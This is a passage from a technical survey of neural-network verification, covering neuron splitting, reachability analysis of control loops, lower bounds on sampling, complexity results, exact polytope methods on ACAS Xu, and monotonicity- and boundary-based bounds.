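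Verifiers therefore often split on neurons. If a ReLU's pre-activation can be positive or negative, the verifier creates one subproblem where it is at least zero and another where it is at most zero. Together these cover every input, and the ReLU is linear in each, so its linear bounds are exact. If k neurons can change sign, there are at most 2^k subproblems, regardless of the number of inputs. That can still be an enormous number, but the verifier often needs only a small fraction of the splits.

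A neuron split can also put the cut in a better place. The spike network changes slope at 0.48, 0.5 and 0.52. Repeatedly bisecting the input cuts at 0.5 first but never exactly at 0.48 or 0.52, while splitting on the three neurons cuts at all three points.

The disadvantage is that the resulting pieces are usually not boxes, so the simple rule for finding a linear function's minimum no longer applies. A method called β-CROWN gets around this. Suppose a subproblem assumes that a neuron's pre-activation z(x) is at least zero. For any number β ≥ 0, subtracting βz(x) from F(x) can only lower it on that piece. Hence

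F(x) ≥ F(x) − βz(x) wherever z(x) ≥ 0,

and a lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is also a lower bound on F over the piece.

For example, let F(x) = x and z(x) = x on the box [−1, 1]. The lower bound on F over the whole box is −1. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which proves the correct bound of 0 on the piece where x ≥ 0. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust β to find the tightest one. This is the β in α,β-CROWN's name.

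Choosing a good neuron to split is harder than choosing an input, because there may be thousands of candidates. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the main strategies. The fastest estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. A more careful strategy uses these estimates to make a shortlist, then computes the actual bound for each candidate on it. α,β-CROWN uses a version of this strategy by default, with a shortlist of adjustable length that is usually kept small to save time.

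Some methods split both inputs and neurons. Albool and Shoukry estimate how much each possible split would reduce the gap between the upper and lower bounds, then choose the best one. Their networks use polynomial activation functions, so fixing a sign doesn't make a neuron linear. They instead divide the neuron's range into a narrow central part and the parts on either side. Splitting p neurons in every combination would produce 3^p pieces, but their nested scheme produces at most 2p + 1.

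### Networks inside control loops

Cell splitting suits networks that control vehicles and machines, because these networks often have only a few inputs, such as position and speed. But the analysis has to cover many time steps, because the network's output affects where the system goes next, which determines the network's next input.

Xiang and colleagues apply their guided method once per control step. They bound the network's outputs, use a separate tool, CORA, to bound the states the system can reach before the next step, and feed the result back into the network. Losing a cell would be especially harmful because every later step would start from an incomplete set of states.

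This method was tested on a cruise control system that adjusts a car's acceleration five times a second. In the test, the car ahead brakes, and the gap between the cars must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The network has five inputs, including the gap, the car's own speed and its speed relative to the car ahead. With 100,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.1, the method proved that the gap stays large enough for five seconds from every starting state in a small box.

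Tighter bounds can also improve a controller's decisions. Everett and colleagues tested a robot that avoids a moving obstacle whose position it knows only to within half a metre. The robot rates each move by the worst value its network could output for any position in that range. Loose bounds made it too cautious, and it took nine seconds to reach its goal. The tighter bounds from greedy splitting cut this to seven seconds, and the robot still avoided the obstacle.

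Some requirements cover all time steps at once. To prove that a system settles at its target, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. α,β-CROWN can check the decrease over a whole region of states. The region is rarely a box, so Li and colleagues enclose it in a box and require that each state in the box either lies outside the region or leads to a decrease in the quantity. This solves the problem of cells that extend past the edge of the input set, because states outside the region satisfy the new requirement.

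Handling one step at a time makes the bounds looser. If the result of each step is a box, the next calculation includes every combination of position and speed within it, even those that never occur together. These errors accumulate. CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, combines all the steps into one calculation and applies linear bounds to the whole. It can split the starting states, the states at a later step, or the network's neurons.

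On two test problems, with 96 pieces in each case, allowing splits at any step instead of splitting only the starting states made the final bound 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume and took 15 to 25 per cent longer. CLIPPER never split a neuron in the main set of tests. Most of the error came from the equations of motion, and few neurons could change sign. In a controller with 500 neurons, only seven could do so in the first pass.

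CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems in that set, which comes from a 2025 competition for verifying control systems. CORA solved eight. If a problem's requirement was false, solving it meant computing bounds on the states the system could reach. CLIPPER failed on a drone with 12 state variables and on a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so a small number of inputs doesn't guarantee success.

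Cell splitting may still work for a controller that uses camera images if a few numbers determine the image. In one emergency braking test, a second network generated the camera image from the distance to the obstacle and four small random values. Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into a grid of 10,000 cells. With one controller, 3,868 cells remained undecided because simulation found no crash from them but the verifier could not prove them safe.

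## What a finite number of runs cannot establish

In the braking test, more simulations might have found a crash from one of the undecided cells. If they hadn't, those cells would have stayed unproven, because a finite set of outputs can't rule out a different output at an untested input. Simulations can support a proof only when combined with a limit on how fast the function changes, and even then the number required can be enormous.

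### Outputs alone

Suppose all we know about a network with one input is that every run has returned 0. For any height H, however large, some network also returns 0 on all of those runs but reaches H elsewhere. It can be 0 everywhere except for a spike between two neighbouring samples a distance g apart. The spike is H high and g wide at the base, so its sides have slope 2H/g, and three ReLU neurons are enough to build it, as in the spike network. Placing the samples closer together makes the spike steeper, but the outputs don't limit how steep it can be.

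The same trick works when the outputs aren't 0, since the spike can be added to any function. The runs therefore put no limit on the outputs at inputs between the tested ones.

Every ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but samples can miss the steep region that determines it. The CLEVER score has this problem because it estimates the constant from sampled gradients. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone prove that the convex hull of randomly sampled outputs converges to the convex hull of the true set as the number of samples grows without limit. That theorem doesn't bound the error for any finite number of samples, and it couldn't without further assumptions, because the network's output can always have a spike narrower than the gaps between samples.

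### Adding a Lipschitz constant

Now suppose that the network's Lipschitz constant is known to be at most 50. The ten midpoint runs of the spike network then prove that every output lies in [−2.5, 2.5], as calculated earlier. This looks wasteful for a network whose true output set is [0, 1], but nobody can improve on it from the same information. Consider

50[ReLU(x − 0.45) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.55)].

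This is the spike network with two of its biases changed. Its Lipschitz constant is also 50 and it also returns 0 at all ten midpoints, but it reaches 2.5 at x = 0.5. Negating its output gives a network that reaches −2.5 there. A method that uses only the ten outputs and the number 50 computes the same bound for all these networks, so that bound has to contain the outputs of every one of them.

The same reasoning gives the best possible limit for any set of runs. If the inputs x₁, …, x_N produced the outputs y₁, …, y_N, the highest value that the function could have at x is

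U(x) = min over i of ( y_i + L‖x − x_i‖ ).

Each run imposes one of these limits, so no function with Lipschitz constant L that fits the runs can exceed U anywhere. But U itself has Lipschitz constant L and fits the runs, so the bound U can't be lowered.

This formula can give a tighter bound than treating each cell separately. Suppose L = 50 and the outputs at 0.45 and 0.55 are 0 and 1. The second run alone gives an upper bound of 3.5 within its cell. The first run also limits how high the output can rise between the two inputs, which lowers the bound there to 3. When neighbouring outputs are equal, as with the ten zeros, combining them does not tighten the bound.

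### The lower limit on runs

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Take the unit cube in n dimensions, cut each side into m equal parts, and suppose there are fewer than mⁿ runs. At least one of the mⁿ cells then contains no run. If c is its centre, the function

b(x) = max(0, L/(2m) − L‖x − c‖),

with the infinity norm, is L/(2m) high at c, falls to 0 at the cell's faces and stays at 0 outside. It has Lipschitz constant L. If every run returned 0, the true function could be 0 everywhere or it could be b, so any valid upper limit must be at least L/(2m).

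A ReLU network can compute this bump exactly. The infinity norm is a maximum of absolute values, and a network can compute |t| as ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) and the larger of two numbers a and b as a + ReLU(b − a). The limit therefore applies even to quite small networks.

If L = 50, the guaranteed upper limit is within 0.1 of the largest sampled output only if L/(2m) is at most 0.1, so m must be at least 250. This takes 250 runs with one input and 250⁵, about 10¹², with five. At a million runs per second, five inputs would take 11 days and ten would take 30 billion years.

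Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help in the worst case. As long as every output is 0, the outputs give no information about where to look next, and the runs still leave a cell empty. Random choices don't help much either. If the bump is equally likely to be in any cell, N runs find it with probability at most N/mⁿ. With five inputs and m = 250, a billion runs have about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

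Yurii Nesterov gives a version of this classic argument from optimisation theory in his textbook *Introductory Lectures on Convex Optimization* (2004). It implies that a partition into mⁿ equal cells, with one run at each centre and a margin of L/(2m), achieves the best worst-case guarantee possible with that many runs, so the exponential growth in the number of cells isn't a defect of partitioning.

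Some functions can be much easier to bound. On the spike network, 27 well-placed runs prove that the output never exceeds 1. One run is at the top of the spike, two are at the ends of its base, and the others are 0.04 apart on the flat parts, so a spike hidden between them could rise to at most 1. But choosing these inputs requires knowing where the spike is.

### Where to put the runs

Dividing the unit cube into mⁿ equal cells and placing a run at the centre of each minimises the largest infinity-norm distance from any point in the cube to its nearest run, a result that goes back to work by Aleksei Sukharev in 1971. A grid with spacing 1/m that includes the cube's edges has (m + 1)ⁿ points. Any two of these points are at least 1/m apart, so a run can be closer than 1/(2m) to at most one of them. With fewer than (m + 1)ⁿ runs, some grid point is therefore at least 1/(2m) from every run.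 When the runs are at the cell centres, no point in the cube is farther than 1/(2m) from the nearest run.

A few extra runs may not improve the worst case. On a unit square, 100 runs at the centres of a 10 by 10 grid put every point within 0.05 of a run. No arrangement of 101 to 120 runs reduces that distance, but 121 runs in an 11 by 11 grid reduce it to about 0.045.

Random inputs are less efficient, because some land in cells that already have one. If K cells are equally likely, the average number of draws needed to hit them all is

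K(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

which is roughly K times the natural logarithm of K. Hitting ten cells takes about 29 draws on average, and after the first ten draws about a third of the cells are still empty. With 250⁵ cells, random sampling needs about 28 times as many runs as there are cells.

The second drawback of random sampling is that it doubles the margin. A random input may fall at the edge of its cell, so the furthest point in the cell can be a full cell width away instead of half. Restoring the original margin requires cells half as wide, which multiplies their number by 2ⁿ. Someone who can choose the inputs has little reason to accept either drawback in a worst-case proof. Random sampling is more useful for guarantees about probability.

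### Random samples of a dynamical system

In July 2026, *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, by Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the verification survey), gave limits of this kind for dynamical systems. They simulate a system from N independent random starting states until time T and record only the endpoints. An estimator must then produce a set within Hausdorff distance r of the set of all possible endpoints, with probability at least 1 − δ. They make four assumptions:

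- The starting set has the same volume as a ball of radius R in n dimensions, where n is the number of state variables.
- Every point of the starting set lies in a ball of some fixed radius r₀ that fits entirely inside the set. This rules out thin spikes and sharp corners, which random samples easily miss.
- The system's equation has Lipschitz constant L, so two paths that start a distance d apart end at most e^{LT}d apart.
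- The probability density of the starting states is everywhere at least ρ times the uniform density.

The last assumption matters even when every region has some chance of being sampled. In one experiment with a disc as the starting set, a million uniformly sampled runs gave an average error of about 0.007. When the sampling density was instead proportional to the fourth power of the distance from the disc's edge, and so fell to zero there, the same number of runs left an error of 0.18.

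Write A for e^{LT}R/r, the size of the stretched starting set relative to the accuracy wanted. The first theorem says that

N ≥ ((4A)ⁿ/ρ) × [n ln(8A) + ln(1/δ)]

samples are enough for every possible endpoint to lie within r of a sampled one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is a random-covering argument. They cover the set of endpoints with at most (8A)ⁿ balls of radius r/2. Since the system can't stretch distances by more than e^{LT}, each ball catches the paths from a patch of the starting set that isn't too small, and a random sample lands in it with probability at least ρ/(4A)ⁿ. The stated number of samples makes it unlikely that any ball stays empty. If none does, every endpoint shares a ball with a sample.

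The second theorem says that if

N < ½ (A/2)ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ)),

then every estimator fails on some system that meets the assumptions, with probability greater than δ. It applies when r and r₀ are small enough relative to the starting set. The proof resembles the hidden bump, but what is hidden is a hole. Two starting sets are identical balls except that each has a small round hole in a different place. The system magnifies everything by e^{LT}, which makes the two final sets differ by more than 2r, so no single estimate can be within r of both. Yet a random start lands where only one of the sets has a hole with probability of only about (2/A)ⁿ, and until that happens the samples can't distinguish the two cases.

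For A = 20, uniform sampling and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, the formulas give:

| State variables | Fewer than this can fail | This many are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 84,000 |
| 5 | 115,000 | 93 billion |
| 10 | 12 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

Liu and colleagues describe the two limits as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true of their dependence on r when the number of variables, n, is fixed. But their constants differ by a factor of 2 × 8ⁿ, about 65,000 for five variables, so the theorems leave the number of runs needed in practice very uncertain. Both limits grow exponentially with n and with T.

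### Searching for extreme endpoints

The second theorem covers only independent samples, so Liu and colleagues ran experiments to test whether choosing starting states more carefully would avoid the exponential growth. They used *adversarial sampling*, a heuristic from Lew and Pavone that begins with a batch of random simulations. It then moves each starting state in the direction that pushes its endpoint furthest from the centre of the endpoints found so far, and simulates again. They counted every simulation towards the total.

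The test system was a simulated robot arm with two, three or four links. Each link adds an angle and a speed, so the arms have four, six and eight state variables. The fitted rates of improvement imply that halving the error requires multiplying the number of simulations by these factors:

| State variables | Random starts | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

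With 3,000 simulations, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39, 36 and 31 per cent for the three arms. With only a few simulations, it was sometimes slightly worse than random sampling, probably because it concentrated on a few extreme directions.

According to the paper's summary, adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. The table suggests a slightly better result, since the rate of improvement was also better for every arm. Adversarial sampling didn't remove the deterioration with each added link. Three arms and a few thousand simulations can't establish how either method behaves in general.

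### Corners and contraction

The July theorems exclude boxes, the most common input set, because boxes have corners. An October follow-up, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), replaces the condition on corners with a number κ. For every point in the starting set, at least a fraction κ of any small enough ball centred on that point must lie inside the set. For a square, κ is 1/4, because a quarter of a small disc centred on a corner lies inside. For a tip with an angle of 15 degrees, κ is 1/24. Both the sufficient and the necessary number of samples are proportional to 1/κ.

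They also replaced L with a constant μ that can be negative when paths draw together. In one test, on a system that spiralled inwards, the error fell to 13 per cent of its initial value over two units of time, almost exactly as calculated from μ. A limit based on L would have allowed the error to grow about 3,800-fold. The gap between the two theorems' constants shrank to 2 × 4ⁿ, or about 2,000 for five variables.

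The new experiments also show that random sampling can take many more runs than necessary. One starting set consisted of nine separate small squares, and at some times the required accuracy was so coarse that a single sample anywhere in a square covered all of it. Nine runs, one in each square, would then have been enough. Random sampling needed 45 to succeed in 95 per cent of trials, close to the 44 predicted by the theory of random covering.

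Further tests of the robot arms used a full box of starting states and a simplified form of adversarial sampling. With 3,000 simulations, this method improved on random sampling by 59 per cent for four state variables, 21 per cent for six and 13 per cent for eight.

### Which steps carry over to networks

The sufficient number of samples carries over directly. Liu and colleagues note that its proof uses only one fact about the system, which is that the map from start to endpoint has a Lipschitz constant. A network is also such a map. If L is now the network's own Lipschitz constant for ordinary Euclidean distance and n its number of inputs,

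N ≥ (1/(ρκ)) × (2LR/r)ⁿ × [ln((4LR/r)ⁿ/κ) + ln(1/δ)]

random runs are enough, provided r isn't too large. For the spike network, R = 0.5 and κ = 1/2. An accuracy of 0.1 with 95 per cent probability then takes about 10,600 uniformly random runs by this formula. The 250 evenly spaced runs achieve the same accuracy with certainty.

Liu and colleagues' lower limit on the number of runs doesn't apply to neural networks. The hard cases in its proof share the same dynamics and differ only in their starting sets, whereas someone analysing a network knows the input set and chooses which inputs to run. Liu and colleagues also say that the limit doesn't cover methods that adapt their sampling or use a model of the system. For networks, the hidden-bump argument gives a limit when the input set is known but the function is not, and this limit applies to adaptive methods too.

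### Reading the weights

The hidden-bump argument treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't apply to methods that read the weights. On the spike network, linear bounds with a single cut prove that the output set lies in [0, 1]. Runs alone can't prove this, even when L is known, because the output might dip slightly below 0 between two tested inputs where it equals 0.

A method that reads the network's weights is limited by computing time rather than by missing information. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) consider a ReLU network with one list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs. They ask whether any input that satisfies the first list produces an output that satisfies the second. If the second list describes the unsafe region, the answer is yes exactly when the network is unsafe.

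Sälzer and Lange prove that this problem is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP, so every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Researchers had claimed the result before, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in their proofs. One proof relied on a violating input as the certificate without showing that such an input can be written with reasonably few digits.

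They repair this by recording which neurons are active. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and finding a suitable input is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. So if any violating input exists, there is one with reasonably few digits. A safety proof must instead show that no violating input exists, and in general this has no such short certificate unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which is widely doubted.

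For the hardness half, they translate logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). To express "a or b or c", the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. Adding up these values for all the clauses of a formula gives the number of clauses only if every clause is true, and further neurons force the inputs to be exactly 0 or 1. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether the network reaches that total would also solve the puzzles quickly. The problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even when the weights and biases can take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

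The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. If there are only a few, it is feasible to try every pattern of active neurons, no matter how many inputs the network has.

### How hardness depends on the number of inputs

Many controllers have only a few inputs, so it matters whether a small input dimension makes the problem easy. The conference version of the same work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), left this question open, and Froese and colleagues have since settled much of it.

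With few inputs and few layers, an exact method is available. It starts with the whole input space as one region. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the space along the surface where its pre-activation is zero, which produces regions where the first layer is linear. The neurons of the next layer cut each of those regions in turn, and so on. In each final region the network is affine, and a linear program finds its largest output. For d inputs and ℓ layers of at most w neurons, counting the output layer, the time is roughly

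w^{(ℓ−1)d}

times a factor that grows moderately with the size of the problem.

The maximum number of linear regions in a network doesn't depend on how steep the network is or how much accuracy is wanted, unlike the lower limit on runs. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most about 79 million linear regions, and checking them all gives the exact maximum output. Runs alone could need 10¹² evaluations to get within 0.1 of that maximum if the Lipschitz constant L is 50.

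The number of inputs is still in the exponent of the running time, though. Froese and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. This hypothesis, which is unproven but widely believed, says that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. If it holds, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so cutting the input space into all its linear regions is essentially the best general method. For some other problems, such as checking whether a network with a single hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs, having more inputs only multiplies the running time by a constant, without changing how fast it grows with the size of the network.

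The proof builds a network out of narrow spikes. It starts from a graph whose nodes are divided into k groups, and asks whether one node can be chosen from each group so that every chosen pair is joined by an edge. This is a known hard problem. The network has one input per group, and its output is a sum of two kinds of terms:

1. Every node gets its own whole number. For each group, a term rises to 1 when that group's input equals the number of one of its nodes and is 0 elsewhere, apart from the narrow sides of each spike.
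2. For each pair of groups, a term rises to 1 when the sum of their two inputs equals the sum for a pair of nodes joined by an edge. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, a sum of 10 can only mean the nodes 2 and 8.

There are k terms of the first kind and k(k − 1)/2 of the second. All of them reach 1 at the same input only if the chosen nodes are all joined to one another. With three groups, the network's maximum is 6 if such a choice exists and at most 5 otherwise. Each spike uses three ReLU neurons in a single hidden layer, as in the spike network.

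The weights of this network show where every spike is, whereas samples can miss a bump. But finding out whether enough of the spikes coincide at a single point may require searching through a huge number of combinations.

These results and the lower limit on the number of runs both concern the worst case, but only these results depend on unproven assumptions.

The same difficulty applies to the Lipschitz constant. The number of runs needed grows with the nth power of the upper limit used for the constant, so a loose limit requires many more runs. Froese and colleagues show that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the true constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a limit that is at most, say, a thousand times too large for every such network.

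## When a finite number of runs is enough

Five runs can determine the spike network's output set exactly if they are at 0, 0.48, 0.5, 0.52 and 1. The outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the graph is a straight line between each run and the next, so the output takes every value from 0 to 1 and no others. Proving this also requires the weights and biases, which show that the slope changes only at 0.48, 0.5 and 0.52. The five outputs alone don't rule out a bump between two runs.

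### Pieces on which the network is affine

With several inputs, the straight segments become *polytopes*, which are bounded convex shapes with flat sides, such as triangles and boxes. Every point x in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners v₁, …, v_k:

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_kv_k,

where the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Affine functions preserve weighted averages. If the network f is affine on the polytope, then

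f(x) = λ₁f(v₁) + … + λ_kf(v_k),

so the outputs are exactly the convex hull of the outputs at the corners. A triangle of inputs takes three runs, however large it is and however steep the network.

The remaining task is to divide the input set into such polytopes. As the previous section noted, fixing the *activation pattern*, the list of active ReLU neurons, makes the network affine. Linear inequalities define each pattern, so the inputs that share it form a polytope within the input box.

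Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, use the neuron-by-neuron cutting described earlier, but keep track of each piece's corners:

1. Compute the next neuron's pre-activation at each corner of a piece. It is affine there, so if no two corners have opposite signs, the neuron doesn't switch inside the piece.
2. If the signs differ, cut the piece in two. The new corners are the points where the cut crosses the piece's edges.
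3. On the negative side of the cut, set the neuron's output to 0.
4. After the last neuron, take the convex hull of the corner outputs for each piece.

The union of these hulls is the exact output set. On the spike network, the procedure cuts at 0.48, 0.5 and 0.52 and ends with the five corners above. Verifiers that split on neurons can stop once a bound is good enough, but this procedure has to determine the state of every neuron in every piece.

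*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) describes an earlier exact method that considers up to 2ⁿ sign combinations for a layer of n neurons. According to Yang and colleagues, older polytope methods also lose time converting between lists of inequalities and lists of corners. Yang's group avoids this with a *face lattice*, which records each piece's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and which of them contain which others. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses a simpler table of which corners lie on each outermost face.

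### How many pieces there are

For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the largest possible number of regions is

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this from a classic result about cutting space with flat surfaces. Three lines, for example, cut a plane into at most seven parts. With two inputs and 100 neurons the limit is 5,051.

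Adding layers can raise the number of straight pieces much faster than adding neurons to a single layer. The function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 neurons and gives 1,024 straight pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons gives at most 21. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers.

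Ordinary networks seem to stay far below the maximum number of regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) explains that when a network's weights produce close to the maximum, a small random change to them removes most of the regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that a network of any depth with random initial weights has on average at most Nᵈ patterns, where N is the total number of neurons. In their experiments, the number of patterns stayed in that range during training.

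The number of regions also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions in the literature and give a small network that has three to seven regions, depending on the definition. The spike network has four regions, or three if the flat parts on either side count as one because they compute the same function. For exact output sets, the regions have to be convex, which is always true of regions defined by activation patterns.

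### Results on ACAS Xu

The standard test for exact methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The five outputs are scores for possible manoeuvres, and the system chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest score.

One network's 300 neurons allow about 10⁹⁰ activation patterns in principle, and 300⁵ is about 2.4 trillion. The actual number can be much smaller. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) found 39,835 regions in one network's test domain. Their program starts in one region and crosses its faces into neighbouring regions until it finds no new ones. It handles each layer's regions in parallel and took 8 seconds, compared with 350 and 1,212 seconds for two other tools. It also found all 6.4 million regions of a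 network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes.

Yang and colleagues tested all 45 ACAS Xu networks on four requirements. Property 1, for example, limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The table compares their total times with those of ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input box and bounds each part:

| Requirement | Networks that meet it | Exact method (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) |
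|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 45 | 31,312 | 467 |
| Property 2 | 6 | 255 | 28,019 |
| Property 3 | 42 | 511 | 759 |
| Property 4 | 42 | 296 | 56 |

The bounding method was 67 times faster on Property 1, where loose bounds were evidently good enough. The exact method took little time on Property 2, probably because it reused its output sets from Property 1, which covers the same inputs. Exact sets can also be used to find every unsafe input. For one network, the inputs that violate Property 2 form a union of 104 polytopes.

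The number of inputs matters more here than the number of neurons. Yang and colleagues also analyzed a network with 3,057 neurons but only three inputs. The analysis produced 462,833 output polytopes and took about five and a half hours.

### Some missing corners

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) present another corner-based method in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*. They tested it on Property 1 with a 24-hour limit. It proved the property for 43 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other two. ExactReach, an implementation of the 2017 exact method, did not finish on any of them. MaxSens, the maximum-sensitivity method, finished on all 45 but reported a violation every time because its bounds were too loose.

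However, the published algorithm isn't exact. It cuts a polytope along all of a layer's switching surfaces at once. The only new corners it adds are the points where those surfaces cross the original edges, plus the origin if the polytope contains it. This can miss some corners when a layer has three or more neurons.

For example, suppose a layer passes three inputs straight to three ReLUs, and each input runs from −1 to 1. The true output set is the cube with sides from 0 to 1. For the part of the input set where all three inputs are positive, the algorithm keeps the corners (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). It omits (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the hull of the remaining five fills only half the cube. The other parts of the input set can't supply the missing outputs, because each of their outputs has at least one coordinate equal to zero. The computed set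 therefore omits outputs such as (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), and a verifier could wrongly certify that the layer never produces them.

Yang and colleagues avoid the error by cutting along one surface at a time. The first cut creates a new face with its own edges, and later cuts cross those edges at the missing corners. The 43 proofs agree with Yang and colleagues' results, so the error caused no wrong verdicts there. The program may also differ from the printed version.

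### Two corners for a monotone network

If an output never falls when any input rises, its minimum over a box is at the corner where every input is at its lower limit, and its maximum is at the opposite corner. Two runs of the network therefore give the output's exact range, even for a box with 784 inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. If the output falls as some inputs rise, those inputs take their upper limits at the minimum and their lower limits at the maximum.

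Whether the output rises or falls as each input increases has to stay the same throughout the cell. The spike network's output never falls as its input goes from 0 to 0.5 and never rises as it goes from 0.5 to 1, so runs at 0, 0.5 and 1 are enough to prove that its output set is [0, 1].

When a network has several outputs, even the exact range of each output gives only the smallest box around the output set, and that box can contain points that the network never outputs.

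Some networks are monotone by construction. If all the weights are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease, every output rises or stays level as any input rises. For other networks, a verifier can check monotonicity with the interval bounds on slopes described earlier. An output is monotone in each input if none of its intervals contains both positive and negative numbers.

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, extends the method to cells where some of the signs are unclear. Take a single input that runs from l to u, and suppose that the slope of f is never below −a, for some a ≥ 0. Then

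f(x) = [f(x) + ax] − ax.

The part in brackets never falls, and −ax never rises. Bounding each part at its own best and worst ends gives

f(l) − a(u − l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) + a(u − l).

If the slope is mostly negative, the method swaps the ends and uses the largest positive slope for a. With several inputs, it runs the network at two opposite corners and adds an error term of this kind for each input whose direction is unclear. When every direction is clear, the error is zero and the range is exact.

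In the tanh cell worked through earlier, where both inputs run from 0 to 0.2, the interval slope limits prove that the second output is monotone in each input, so two corners give its exact range. For the first output, the slope in the first input lies between −0.075 and 0.566, so its sign is unclear. The error term is 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.015, so the bound extends 0.015 past the true range at each end. The earlier bound, which used the same slope limits around a run at the centre, extended 0.074 past the true range at one end and 0.037 at the other. On a cell half as wide with the same centre, the lower slope limit rises to about 0.09, so two corners also give the first output's exact range.

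Over a whole deep network, the slope intervals can become very wide. Meyer therefore applies the method to every sequence of consecutive layers and keeps the tightest bounds, which takes L(L + 1)/2 calculations for L layers. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the resulting bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than those from interval propagation. With two hidden layers, they were at least as tight as CROWN's linear bounds for 70 per cent of the images, but took 15 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 for CROWN. With six hidden layers, the share fell to 16 per cent.

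The method's main advantage is that it works for any activation function with bounded slopes, including ones that fall before they rise. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) applies it to networks whose weights and biases are uncertain.

### Only the edge for an invertible network

If a continuous function on an interval never gives the same output for two different inputs, it must always rise or always fall, so its values at the two endpoints determine its range. In higher dimensions, the boundary of the input set plays the role of the endpoints.

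Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, use this for networks that are continuous and invertible on the input set and have as many outputs as inputs. Under these conditions, if an input x is inside the input set and not on its edge, the outputs from inputs around x fill a small region around the network's output f(x), so f(x) can't be on the edge of the output set. Every output on that edge therefore comes from the edge of the input set.

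A safety proof then only needs to bound the outputs from the edge of the input set, provided that the safe region doesn't enclose an unsafe pocket. If some output were unsafe, a path through the unsafe region could lead from it to points far outside the output set. That path would cross the edge of the output set at an unsafe output, which the bounds have ruled out.

Liang and colleagues require that any loop in the safe region can shrink to a point without leaving the region. This condition isn't strict enough in three dimensions, because a hollow ball satisfies it. An output set could have its whole boundary inside the shell and still fill the unsafe hollow. Convex safe regions, such as boxes, avoid the problem.

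The edge still contains infinitely many inputs, so the method has to divide it into cells and bound the network's output over each one. Liang and colleagues tested it on the same five-neuron tanh network, with the unit square as the input set. Covering the edge took 400 cells, compared with 10,000 for the whole square at the same spacing.

Dividing only the faces of the input box saves less as the number of inputs grows. With m divisions per side, a box in n dimensions has mⁿ cells, and its 2n faces have 2n × mⁿ⁻¹ in total, which is fewer only if m is greater than 2n. With five inputs and ten divisions per side, both counts are 100,000, although the bounds on the faces may be tighter because one input is fixed on each face.

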